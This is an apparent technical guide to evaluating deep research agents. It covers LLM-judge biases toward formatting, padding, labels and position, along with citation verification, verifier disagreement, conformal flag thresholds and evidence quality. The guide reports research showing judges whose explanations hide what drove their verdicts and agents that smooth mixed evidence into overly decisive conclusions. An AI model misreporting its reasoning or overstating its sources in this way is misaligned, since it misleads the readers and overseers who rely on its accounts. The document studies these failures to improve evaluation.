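Whether judges favour long answers depends on the judge and on what the extra words contain. All five of Soumik's judges usually preferred a complete answer to one cut to about 40% of its length, as they should. Padding is a better test because it adds words without adding substance. Lukassen and colleagues found in October 2026 that padding the better of two answers made five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, less likely to choose it. Padding changed 10 to 19 more verdicts per 100 than resending the same prompt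 did. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older judge, rewarded padding.

A correlation between length and score is weak evidence of bias on its own. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), all six judges tended to score longer answers to the same question higher, with median rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. But one group of writers produced answers 2.3 times as long as another group's, and the two groups' average scores were nearly equal, at 0.868 and 0.875. Within a question, the longer answer tended to cover more of the rubric and scored higher for that coverage.

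*RubricAtlas* found that both of its judges scored longer research reports higher for completeness, while *DEER* found almost no correlation between length and overall quality across 800 reports. These findings may be compatible because longer reports naturally tend to be more complete, so length may not have biased the scores in either study.

Position bias has faded in the newest judges, but unevenly. For the 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested, swapping the order of two answers changed at most 6 verdicts per 100 beyond chance, compared with 21 for GPT-4o and 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and measured how far the first answer's win rate was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Flash was one of the judges that had shown almost no position bias in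 Soumik's test, but that test was probably too easy because it used two identical answers and allowed a tie.

Asking a judge the same question repeatedly doesn't reveal this kind of bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash was among the most consistent judges that Norman and colleagues tested, with a test–retest reliability above 0.95.

### Weak ideas in impressive wording

Style includes wording as well as Markdown. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of wording with SciStyleBench, a benchmark of 600 scientific ideas taken from conference papers, each in 15 versions. Some versions change only the presentation, for example by adding words, grand visions or overconfident claims. Others change the substance by removing the support for an idea, breaking its logic or adding useful information. A few change both, such as a hollow idea presented as a visionary breakthrough.

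Ji and colleagues use three measures:

- The Style Bias Index is the average absolute difference between a judge's score for a restyled idea and its score for a neutral paraphrase. Lower is better. (The published formula also subtracts the score of a plain version from both, but this cancels out.)
- The Substance Recognition Rate is how often the version with better substance gets the higher score.
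- The Adversarial Win Rate is how often a solid idea in plain wording outscores a weak one in impressive wording.

In both rates a tie counts as a failure. These are the averages for four general-purpose judges, from Llama 3.1 8B to DeepSeek-V3.2:

| | Style Bias Index | Substance Recognition Rate | Adversarial Win Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judging | 0.566 | 50.4% | 55.4% |
| Judge told to consider the influence of style | 0.581 | 55.1% | 57.1% |
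| Judge with a trained style detector | 0.501 | 75.9% | 89.9% |

A plainly worded solid idea beat a well-packaged weak one in only 55.4% of cases. Warning the judge about style hardly helped. The style detector, a small model trained on 2,000 examples, identifies the kind of styling in a text for the judge and warns against rewarding it. The detector mainly improved judges' ability to recognize substance and reduced their sensitivity to style only slightly.

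The averages hide large differences between models. When given no background literature, Llama 3.1 8B recognized better substance in 2% of cases and the smaller Qwen3.5-4B in 86%. Most of the models tested were small, so the figures are a poor guide to how the best judges of late 2026 would perform.

Style also affected which ideas a judge would select. Restyling the ideas changed 4.6% of a judge's top 5 and 15.9% of its top 30. Some of these changes may have been justified, because two human annotators found that restyling had changed the quality of about one in ten ideas.

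A low Style Bias Index can also come from a judge that gives everything the same score. OpenReviewer, a model trained to review papers, had an index of 0.078 when it received literature from the idea's field, but its other two scores were zero. Ji and colleagues call this score collapse and argue against using the index alone.

### References and labels as surface cues

A citation can also sway a judge whether or not its source exists, because it looks like support. When Lukassen and colleagues added invented books, web addresses and quotations to answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose those answers 6 to 12 percentage points more often. The five judges of 2026 chose them 14 to 39 points less often.

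It is unclear whether the newer judges are right to penalize answers for invented references. Some of the references were implausible, which may justify the penalty. But the judges also penalized the better answer when it included such a reference, and the test had no real references for comparison. A judge that sees only the report can at best guess from a citation's appearance whether it is real.

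Claims about who wrote a text can also sway judges. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached false labels to pairs of answers, then swapped the labels. Judges favoured answers labelled as an expert's, followed by a human's and then a language model's. Labels giving the answer's date had larger effects. Swapping "1950" and "2025" changed how often GPT-4o picked the first answer by 30 percentage points on factual questions and 16 on creative writing. Preferring recent answers may be reasonable for factual questions, but it is hard to defend for creative writing.

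For a research report, the simplest protection is to remove the agent's name, the company's name and any claims about the author's expertise before judging. The publication dates of the sources should stay, because they bear on evidence quality.

### Explanations that hide the reason

Such biases are harder to catch because judges rarely say that a label, such as one naming an expert as the author, influenced their verdict. At least 30% of GPT-4o's verdicts on the factual questions changed with the date label, but none of its explanations mentioned the date. Two other judges, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B, mentioned the date in about half of their explanations on factual questions and almost never on creative writing. On the factual questions, the label still moved their choices by more than 30 points. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier study with similar labels, found no mention of them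 in any explanation.

A judge's explanation may therefore be a rationalization that leaves out what drove the verdict. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, also found explanations that followed a label when the verdict didn't. They gave five small judge models pairs of equivalent summaries, with labels attributing one to a language model and the other to an older program. When false labels left the verdict unchanged, about 43% of Mistral-7B's explanations still matched the labels, according to an automatic measure, compared with 10% or less for three of the other judges.

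Reading a judge's explanations helps find criteria it has misread, but it can't rule out bias, because a judge that praises a report's "thorough analysis" may be responding to its headings. The only way to find out is to change the headings and see whether the verdict changes.

### Remedies and their costs

The first step is to convert every report to the same plain format before the judge sees it. A short program can easily strip bold type, bullet symbols and heading marks. Tables are harder because each row has to become a sentence that keeps the comparison, such as one giving both a study's follow-up period and its result. If a language model does the conversion, someone should check that it hasn't dropped a number or a citation. Soumik recommends a common format but didn't test it, and a common format doesn't remove differences in length or tone.

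The second step is to score presentation separately, from the original formatted version. DRACO does this, and so does Du and colleagues' main judge, whose readability score *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) adopts. But separate scores from a single prompt can still influence each other. In SciStyleBench the judges gave five scores at once, and style changed the feasibility score by an average of 0.702 points, even though restyling an idea doesn't make it more feasible. Lagonsin reports that Google's guidance recommends a separate evaluator for each criterion. For a 20,000-token report graded on 20 criteria, this takes about 400,000 input tokens if each evaluator reads the whole report, compared with 20,000 for one prompt.

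The third step is to require a quoted passage for each verdict. Tapwal and colleagues had their judges write notes with quotations first, then score from those notes alone, and only then choose a winner. Padding one of two summaries shifted 4–11% of verdicts towards the padded summary under direct judging, and at most 2% with this method. Judges that reasoned through a list of criteria without first recording their evidence did worse than direct judging, at 9–14%. This may be because they could use criteria such as fluency to justify rewarding padding.

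Quoting takes more steps and more output. It also produced more ties, which was correct here because the summaries were equivalent. Tapwal and colleagues tested only small models on summaries and gave no margins of error, so the benefit for strong judges and long reports is uncertain. A program should check that each quotation appears in the report. When the judge decides that something is missing, it has no passage to quote, so it can give the closest one it found.

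### A paired style test

The fourth step is to test the judge that will actually be used, with reports like those it will grade. For example, the plain version of the congestion-charge report has no headings, and its summary table becomes a paragraph, but every claim, citation and conflicting finding stays in the same order, flaws included. The scores for faithfulness, evidence quality and depth should therefore be the same for both versions, and only the presentation score may change.

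A third version guards against score collapse. It is also in plain prose, but it explains the conflict by pointing out that the studies that found no change followed the children for a much shorter time. Here are invented depth scores, out of 10, from three judges:

| Judge | Original, with headings and table | Same content in plain prose | Plain prose, conflict explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 5 | 6 |
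| B | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 7 |

Only judge C passes. Judge A gives two points for layout and ranks the formatted report without an explanation above the plain report that has one. Judge B ignores layout but also misses the explanation.

Scores vary by chance, so a reasonable test might use 50 reports rather than one and grade every version twice. The second grading shows how often the judge changes its verdict on an unchanged text. Lukassen and colleagues subtract this rate from the rate of changes seen with a cue. If a judge changes 9 of 100 yes-or-no verdicts when the layout changes and 3 of 100 when nothing changes, the layout accounts for about 6. Lukassen and colleagues report a bias only when the lower end of the 95% interval is above 5 per 100, but comparing closely matched agents may require a stricter limit.

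Small tests can detect only large biases. If a pairwise judge picks at random between a formatted and a plain report in each of 50 pairs, with no ties, the measured style bias will fall between about −0.28 and +0.28 in 95% of tests.

The rewrites need checking too. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) tested style by putting a bullet mark in front of a single answer and warns that the result depends on the answer's length, so the test should use full-length reports instead of short extracts. A person who hasn't seen the scores should also confirm that each rewrite preserved the content, because one in ten restyled ideas in SciStyleBench changed in quality.

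Grading three versions of 50 reports twice takes 300 gradings, which would cost $39 at the 13 cents per query that Du and colleagues' judge cost in 2025. The human check costs far more, because even the 50 plain versions take about 17 hours at 20 minutes each. But the checked reports can be reused whenever the judge model or its prompt changes.

### Is some preference for structure earned?

A judge's preference for clear structure could be legitimate, because structure helps readers. Soumik's results give this some support. Style bias was strongest on technical and factual questions, where lists and headings are most useful, and weakest on creative writing. Claude's bias, for example, was 1.00 on factual questions and zero on creative writing, though each topic had only 10 questions. People also chose markdown slightly more than half the time. They were reading fairly short answers, and their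 preference might be much stronger for a 20,000-word report, which is hard to navigate without headings.

This is a good reason to have a presentation score and give it real weight when the reader has to find things quickly. It doesn't justify a higher faithfulness score, because a heading can't make a cited page support a claim. If readers choose markdown 57% of the time but a judge chooses it 97% of the time, most of the judge's preference doesn't reflect readers' needs.

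The boundary between structure and content is less clear than the objection or the reply suggests. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), human annotators score "presentation form" and "logical structure" separately, but they assess whether headings match the text below them as part of logical structure. A table that lists each asthma study's follow-up period beside its result might show why the studies disagree. That comparison deserves the same credit for depth whether it appears in a table or a paragraph.

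## Checking whether cited sources support the claims

The only way to find the two bad citations in the report on the congestion charge is to open the cited pages and compare them with the claims. A verifier is a judge whose only task is to decide whether a given passage supports a given claim.

An evaluator extracts the claims from the report, pairs each one with its citations, fetches the cited pages and finds the relevant passages. A verifier then gives a verdict on each claim, and the evaluator combines the verdicts into a score. A mistake in an early step can look like a mistake by the agent. For example, if the evaluator fetches a cookie notice instead of a study, the verifier will correctly find no support in it, and the report will lose credit for a good citation.

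The procedure tests only faithfulness, so a citation can pass even if its source is unreliable.

### Extracting the claims

A sentence can contain several claims. Suppose the asthma report includes the sentence "Hospital admissions for childhood asthma fell by 12%, and school absences fell too", and the cited page confirms only the admissions figure. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) argues that checking whole sentences penalizes such sentences too heavily and rewards short, unnatural ones with a single claim. Its method checks each claim separately against the sentence's citations.

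Splitting a sentence into separate claims can remove context that the verdict depends on. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example of a podcast about electric vehicles in which John Smith supported government regulations. The extracted claim "John Smith supports government regulations" may look false to a checker who finds that Smith opposed regulating AI. Similarly, "admissions fell by 12%" omits the city, age group and years.

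Their extraction method, Claimify, has a language model work through each sentence in three stages:

1. In selection, the model removes opinions and anything else that evidence can't settle.
2. In disambiguation, it decides whether readers would agree on what the sentence means. If they wouldn't, it drops the whole sentence.
3. In decomposition, it splits the rest into claims that make sense alone. It puts inferred context in square brackets, so a checker can see which words weren't in the original.

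Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with three other methods on answers from Microsoft Copilot, using GPT-4o throughout:

| Method | Extracted claims that follow from the text | Verifiable details captured |
|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% |

About one in nine of the claims DnD extracted didn't follow from the text, so a verifier could penalize a report for something that isn't in it. The claims VeriScore extracted were almost always accurate but left out 44% of the verifiable details, and a false claim that isn't extracted can't lower the report's score.

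Human checks of the verdicts can miss this problem too. *GANDR* (2026), a system that audits legal answers, had annotators label only the claims its own tool had extracted, so they couldn't detect any it dropped. Someone should therefore compare a sample of the extracted claims with the report.

### Finding the right page and passage

The next step is to decide which citation belongs to which claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) uses a program that applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. This suits writers who put one reference at the end of a paragraph, but it can create false pairs. If an uncited claim in the asthma report comes just before a cited one, the program gives it the next claim's citation, and the report appears to have nine citations, three of them bad.

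A language model can match citations by meaning instead. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) does this as part of a method for tracing errors to the agent that introduced them. Wu and colleagues treat every link in a claim's paragraph as a candidate source, and their verifier first decides whether each link belongs to the claim.

Fetching the page can fail because the page has moved, a paywall blocks the program or the connection times out. Onweller and colleagues found that only one of GPT-5.4's 2,159 links failed, compared with 19% of Llama 4 Maverick's. Some pages never existed. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3–13% of web addresses were fabricated and warns that support scores are too high if they assume the pages exist.

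Suppose one of the two bad citations in the asthma report leads to a dead link. If the evaluator drops it from the count, the share of good citations rises from 6/8 to 6/7. But a dead link doesn't show that the claim is wrong, and Wu and colleagues tell their verifier not to treat a failed download as a contradiction. It is best to count dead links separately and to save each page when the agent opens it, which also shows whether the page existed then.

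Even with the right page, the verifier needs the right passage, and shortening the text can remove the evidence. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) cuts costs by having a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, summarize each page before the check, but a summary can leave out the figure a claim depends on. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) warn that keeping only the start of a passage makes the share of unsupported citations look several times higher.

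They slide a window of 600 characters along the text in steps of 300 and accept the claim if any window supports it. Because the windows overlap, any sentence of up to 300 characters fits entirely within at least one of them. But a text of 30,000 characters has 99 windows, each of which is another chance to accept a bad citation, and no window can contain both a result on one page and a condition stated three pages later. Hirsch and colleagues avoid the second problem. Their verifier copies every supporting passage, a program confirms that the quotations are exact, and the verifier then decides whether the passages together support the sentence.

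### Choosing a verdict

Suppose the asthma report claims that admissions for childhood asthma fell by 12% in the two years after the charge began. The verdict depends on what the cited page contains:

| Content of the cited page | Verdict |
|---|---|
| A 12% fall among children over those two years | Supported |
| A 12% fall over those two years, with no mention of age | Partly supported |
| No change among children over those two years | Contradicted |
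| A description of the charge that doesn't mention asthma | Absent |

Judges are better at detecting that a claim is poorly supported than at identifying what is wrong with the support. In *GANDR*, the tool's four-way verdicts matched those of two law-trained annotators 45.8% of the time (a kappa of 0.275), though the tool and the annotators often agreed that the support was inadequate. *LLMpedia* (2026) found that an expert and the judge disagreed most often about whether the evidence contradicted a claim or just didn't mention it. Hirsch and colleagues had better results with GPT-5 mini, which matched the human label on 76% of 50 sentences (a kappa of 0.62). Their labels mostly describe citation problems, such as a missing citation.

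Written rules can settle some of the difficult cases. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tells its judge to use only the quoted passage as evidence, to mark a claim as contradicted if any of its points conflicts with the passage, and to choose the stricter verdict when in doubt. Such rules also change the score. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that one annotator accepted, probably because its criterion for overstatement was stricter than the annotator's. The judges agreed more closely with a second annotator, who labelled different claims. Each of the three judges tested rejected only 3 to 5 of the 55 claims that this annotator accepted.

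How an evaluator counts partial support can change which agent ranks higher. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) gives verdicts on 77,272 claims by four agents. Only 1–2% of each agent's claims were refuted, but 27–42% were partially verified. If only full verification counts, Codex scores 47% and Claude 37%. If partial verification counts too, Claude leads by 80% to 74%. If claims marked "N/A" are also left out, Codex leads again, by 91% to 87%. An evaluator should therefore publish the number of each verdict as well as the final score.

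It also helps to check whether a citation supports a claim separately from whether the claim is true. Wu and colleagues' verifier gives one verdict on whether the original citation supports the claim and another on whether all the available evidence does. If a different study confirms the 12% fall, the claim may well be true, but the original citation still doesn't support it.

### Citation precision and recall

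Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, combine the verdicts into two scores. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claims, and citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{T_{fs} + T_{ps}}{N} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{fully supported claims}}{\text{claims that need a citation}}$$

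$N$ is the number of citations, and $T_{fs}$ is the number that fully support their claims. $T_{ps}$ is the number that partially support their claims, counted only when a claim's citations together support all of it and none does alone. For example, a sentence might say that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, with a separate source for each benefit. Neither source supports the whole sentence, but together they do, so both citations count toward $T_{ps}$.

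In the asthma report, six of the eight citations support their claims, so six of the ten claims have full support:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{6}{8} = 0.75 \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{6}{10} = 0.60$$

Their harmonic mean, the citation F1, is 0.67. In 2023, Liu and colleagues had people grade four search engines and found average precision of 74.5% and recall of 51.5%. The invented report would therefore have been slightly better than average. Answers that people found more useful tended to have less accurate citations, with a correlation of −0.96.

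Precision and recall measure different faults. If the agent adds an irrelevant second citation to each of the six supported claims, precision falls to 6/14, or 0.43, while recall stays at 0.60. If it instead deletes the two bad citations, precision rises to 1 and recall is still 0.60. Deleting the four unsupported claims as well would make both scores perfect, but so would cutting the report to a single well-cited sentence. Neither score measures how much the report covers, so the number of supported claims should be reported with them.

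Published scores can differ because papers define them differently. Liu and colleagues require a citation for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", whereas Hirsch and colleagues first have a model remove sentences that don't need a citation. If the model removed one of the asthma report's two uncited claims, recall would rise to 6/9, or 0.67.

Papers also differ in how they treat partial support. Suppose a claim has one citation that fully supports it and another that supports part of it. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023) counts both as correct, but Liu and colleagues count only the first.

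### Conclusions that go beyond their sources

A claim can have a supporting citation and still mislead. The asthma report might cite one study that shows a fall in admissions and two that show no change. If the report concludes that the charge reduced asthma, a verifier that reads only the first study may approve that claim.

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) measures smoothing, in which an agent turns mixed evidence into a conclusion that is more decisive than its sources allow. It extracts a report's main conclusions and runs two agents on the cited documents. One collects evidence for each conclusion, and the other looks for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A judge then scores each conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5, and a score of 3 or more means the conclusion is materially misleading.

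On four sets of research questions, 85–93% of Gemini Deep Research's conclusions scored 3 or more, compared with 45–54% for Claude Opus 5.5 with web search and 23–32% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Lower shares are better, so Luna did comparatively well even though it opened only 19% of the pages it cited. The shares scoring 3 or more may be somewhat high because an agent that searches for limitations can find one for almost any conclusion, and the judge has to decide which ones matter.

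Splitting a report into smaller claims doesn't solve this problem, because a qualification the report leaves out isn't among the claims to check. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) tested this with answers that gave only half of a reference answer. When the judges split the answer into claims and checked each one, GPT-4.1 recognized 16% of these answers as incomplete and Claude Opus 4.6 recognized 55.5%. When they split the reference instead and checked whether the answer covered each part, the figures rose to 87% and 95%.

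Zhang's test is stricter than a faithfulness check should be, because a report doesn't have to repeat everything on a cited page. But a verifier could use the same method for qualifications, listing the conditions the source attaches to a finding, such as the age group or length of follow-up, and checking that the report keeps any whose omission would change the finding's meaning.

### Working links, relevant pages and supported facts

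Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models in May 2026 on research questions from two benchmarks. They checked each citation at three levels: whether the link works, whether the page is relevant to the claim and whether the page supports the facts in it. A program does the first check and a judge model does the other two. These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Working link | Relevant page | Supported facts |
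|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

A reader who clicks on a few of GPT-5.4's links and finds each page on topic would probably trust the report, but the judge found support for fewer than half of the model's cited claims. Checking that links work and lead to relevant pages is therefore a poor substitute for checking that the pages support the claims.

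Onweller and colleagues then varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, for two models. The table gives the share of citations with supported facts:

| Tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

GPT-5.4's score fell by 62 percentage points and Claude's by 22, an average of 42. At every depth, at least 92% of links worked and at least 92% of pages were relevant, so an evaluator who checked only links and relevance would have missed the decline.

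Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload, in which a model that has read more pages is more likely to mix up their contents. The checking method may also have contributed, because it compares each claim with one cited page at a time. A sentence that correctly combines two studies can therefore fail the check against both, and longer research may produce more such sentences. The fall is uneven, with more than half of GPT-5.4's drop coming between 2 and 10 calls. The results have no margins of error.

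The verifier may also have been too strict. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same company, tested eight judges on 624 pairs of claims and citations from a single report. The researchers had put errors into about 60% of the claims. For example, one claim called a Taylor series a finite sum, while the cited textbook describes an infinite one. The judges rejected at least 86% of the altered claims for every type of error, but they also rejected between 18% (GPT-5.4-mini) and 47% (GPT-OSS-120B) of the good citations.

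This kind of error can change a score considerably. If a judge rejects 30% of good citations and never accepts a bad one, a measured score of 47.7% means the true score is about 68%. Strictness alone is less likely to explain why scores fall as the number of tool calls rises, unless claims from longer research are also harder to check.

### How much the score depends on the verifier

In July 2026, Goo and colleagues directly measured how the choice of verifier affects the share of citations judged unsupported. Four open models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 families answered scientific questions, either without retrieval or through two published research systems, OpenScholar and PaperQA2. Five verifiers then checked the same outputs. The most lenient verifier's lowest rate of unsupported citations was about 3%, and the strictest verifier's highest rate was about 18%.

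Goo and colleagues ran all five verifiers on 208 pairs, each a scientific claim and a passage, from the human-labeled dataset SciFact to see which was right. Recall here (as distinct from citation recall) is the share of good citations that a verifier accepts. Specificity is the share of bad citations that it rejects.

| Verifier | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B, a small model trained to check citations | 90% | 54% |
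| OpenScholar's own checker | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS, a toolkit for grading answers based on retrieved text | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa-NLI, a model trained to decide whether one text follows from another | 25% | 97% |

No verifier beat another on both specificity and recall. Their balanced accuracies were much closer, from 61% for DeBERTa to 72% for AttrScore. Three of them also give scores instead of plain verdicts, and these three ranked citations about equally well, scoring a randomly chosen good citation above a randomly chosen bad one 87–90% of the time. They differed mainly in how high a score a citation needed to be accepted.

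Goo and colleagues conclude that much of the rise from 3% to 18% comes from strict verifiers rejecting good citations. They are probably right, but we can't tell from the SciFact figures how much of the rise this explains. DeBERTa accepted only 25% of the good citations in SciFact but 82% of a sample of the agents' citations, which must have been much easier for it. We therefore can't use a verifier's error rates on one dataset to correct its results on another.

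The verifiers also flagged different citations. Goo and colleagues measured agreement on flags as

$$A = \frac{2d}{f_1 + f_2}$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the numbers of citations that two verifiers flag and $d$ is the number that both flag. In a sample of 300 citations, the three verifiers that give scores had an agreement of only 0.27 to 0.30. Their published rates imply that AttrScore flagged 13 citations and GPT-4o flagged 20, but only 5 were the same, so the agreement is 10/33, or 0.30. The two verifiers would report fairly similar totals and send a reviewer to mostly different sentences.

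Agreement on which citations were supported was 0.90 to 0.96, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly all citations are good.

None of the five verifiers is a leading model of 2026, and newer judges seem to agree more. In Leung and colleagues' test, pairs of judges gave the same verdict in 77–94% of cases, with kappas of 0.54 to 0.86. But that test contained many deliberate errors, which may be easier to agree on than the rare, subtle errors in a real report. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), human annotators confirmed 97% of one automatic checker's "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. An "unsupported" label is therefore better treated as a reason to check the citation than as proof that it is bad.

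### A threshold with a guaranteed catch rate

Goo and colleagues set the threshold for flagging so that it catches a chosen share of the unsupported citations even with a mediocre verifier, rather than trying to build a better one. Their method, split conformal prediction, needs a verifier that scores each citation from 0 to 1, where a low score means that support is unlikely. It also needs a calibration set of citations that people have already labelled.

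Take the $n$ citations in the calibration set that people labelled unsupported and sort their scores from lowest to highest, $s_{(1)} \le s_{(2)} \le \dots \le s_{(n)}$. Choose $\alpha$, the share of unsupported citations that may slip through. Then calculate

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The threshold is the $k$-th score, $s_{(k)}$, and the rule is to flag every citation that scores at or below it.

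To see why this works, imagine that a new unsupported citation arrives. Its score could fall below all $n$ calibration scores, above all of them or in any gap between them, which makes $n+1$ possible places. If the new citation is the same kind of case as the old ones, each place is equally likely. The rule catches it if it lands in one of the first $k$ places, so

$$P(\text{caught}) \ge \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha$$

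The second inequality holds because $k$ was rounded up. Ties can only help, since the rule also flags scores equal to the threshold.

With 99 unsupported citations and $\alpha = 0.10$, $k = 100 \times 0.9 = 90$. The threshold is the 90th-lowest score, and the rule catches a new unsupported citation with probability at least 90/100.

With only eight unsupported citations, $(8+1) \times 0.9 = 8.1$, which rounds up to $k = 9$, but there is no ninth score to use as the threshold. Using the highest of the eight would guarantee only 8/9, or 89%, so the evaluator has to flag every citation to guarantee 90%. A usable threshold requires at least nine unsupported citations, and with exactly nine, it is the highest of their scores.

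The extra 1 in the formula matters most for small samples. In Goo and colleagues' test, with 25 calibration scores and a target of 90%, taking the 90th percentile caught 85% of unsupported citations, while the corrected rule caught 92%. With 200 scores, the difference almost disappeared.

### When the guarantee fails and what it costs

The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration scores and the new score is equally likely. The scores can follow any distribution, but the new unsupported citations must be like the old ones.

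Goo and colleagues calibrated the threshold on questions about research papers, using passages from the same paper that didn't answer the question as the unsupported cases. AttrScore recognized these easily, giving them an average score of 0.20. The unsupported claims in SciFact were harder because their passages covered the right topic, and they averaged 0.50. A threshold that caught 90% of the easy cases caught only 37% of the hard ones. Recalibrating on the hard cases raised that to 90%, but the new threshold flagged about 46% of the agents' citations, while the old one had flagged roughly 3% of OpenScholar's and 6% of PaperQA2's.

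The guarantee does not limit false flags. If 50 of 1,000 citations were unsupported and as hard to detect as those in SciFact, a threshold that flags 46% of all citations and catches 90% of the unsupported ones would flag 460, of which 45 would be unsupported and 415 supported. Checking all 460 at two minutes each would take more than 15 hours.

The 90% catch rate is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 independent scores and no ties, the true rate for a particular threshold will usually be between about 83% and 95%. The guarantee covers only whether a citation supports its claim, so the rule never flags the two uncited claims in the asthma report. The rule also doesn't test whether a conclusion is correct. When Goo and colleagues compared the verifier's output with the yes-or-no conclusions of medical studies, agreement was barely above chance (kappa = 0.02).

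Some flagged citations need only a different source. Goo and colleagues' system uses BM25, a standard method of ranking texts by shared words, to find another retrieved passage, which the verifier then checks. In 69% of 1,375 test questions, BM25 gave the top rank to the passage that people had chosen. The verifier's check is essential because a passage that contradicts a claim shares about as many words with it as one that supports it. In the agents' real outputs, though, most of the flagged claims had no support in any retrieved passage. An evaluator who uses this repair should grade the original citation first, or the agent will get credit for the system's correction.

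For a new setting, Goo and colleagues recommend labelling at least 200 flagged citations from the system under test and recalibrating on them. But this sample leaves out unsupported citations with high scores, which are the most likely to be missed. The resulting threshold would therefore be too low. A random sample of all citations avoids this problem but takes more work. If 5% of citations are unsupported, finding 99 of them means labelling about 2,000 citations.

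## Judging the quality of the evidence

A citation can pass a verifier's check and still be weak evidence, because the verifier's prompt doesn't cover who issued the source, whether later studies conflict with it, or whether the agent left out better evidence. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) adds that citation checks miss any claim without a citation.

In *DREAM*, Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much a citation check can miss. They wrote 15 pairs of claims, each with one true and one false, and gave every claim a web page that supports it. One false claim, that about 46% of bitcoin transactions are illegal, cites an outdated 2019 study. They then gradually replaced the true claims with false ones. The citation score from DeepResearch Bench (Du and colleagues) stayed close to 100% even when all 15 claims were false.

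### Six questions about evidence

A judge can assess the evidence behind a claim by answering six narrower questions:

| Question | Example from the asthma report |
|---|---|
| Authority: is this source in a position to know this? | The city's transport office knows what drivers pay, but it isn't an authority on asthma. |
| Directness: does the source measure what the claim is about? | A fall in traffic fumes is only indirect evidence of a fall in asthma. |
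| Independence: do the sources have separate origins? | Three claims cite one press release. |
| Date: is the evidence recent enough for this claim? | First-year figures can't show what happened in the third year. |
| Sufficiency: is there enough evidence for a claim this strong? | One small study may justify "may have reduced", but not "reduced". |
| Contrary evidence: does the report find it and weigh it? | The report lists conflicting findings but doesn't weigh them. |

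Automatic scores for evidence quality are often based on something easier to measure. *SourceBench* (2026) rates each source from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including objectivity, author accountability and the authority of the website. Its freshness score depends on when the page was last updated, but a recently updated page may still contain old figures.

Ben Avraham and colleagues' measure of authority rates whole websites from 1 to 10, with government agencies at 9 or 10. Yet one of their own 15 false claims, that cracking your knuckles can increase the risk of arthritis, cites a page on the US National Institutes of Health's site. The ratings can also depend on the judge. For the same agent on the same tasks, the average was 9 out of 100 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and 61 with DeepSeek V3.2, though the agent cited very little, so a few links may account for the difference. Judging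 a source's authority separately for each claim is safer than rating whole websites.

Contrary evidence is the hardest of the six to judge from the report alone, because the judge can't see what the agent left out. *DeepTRACE* (2025) tested deep research agents in August 2025 and found one-sided answers in 54.7–94.8% of cases, depending on the agent.

### Counting independent sources

Three of the asthma report's six supported claims cite the same press release, which counts as one source. The other three claims can add at most one source each, so the report has at most four independent sources. If one of the other pages is a news story based on the press release, the total falls to three. If the remaining two pages also use the same hospital records as each other, it falls to two. Each claim has only one citation, so none has independent confirmation in the report.

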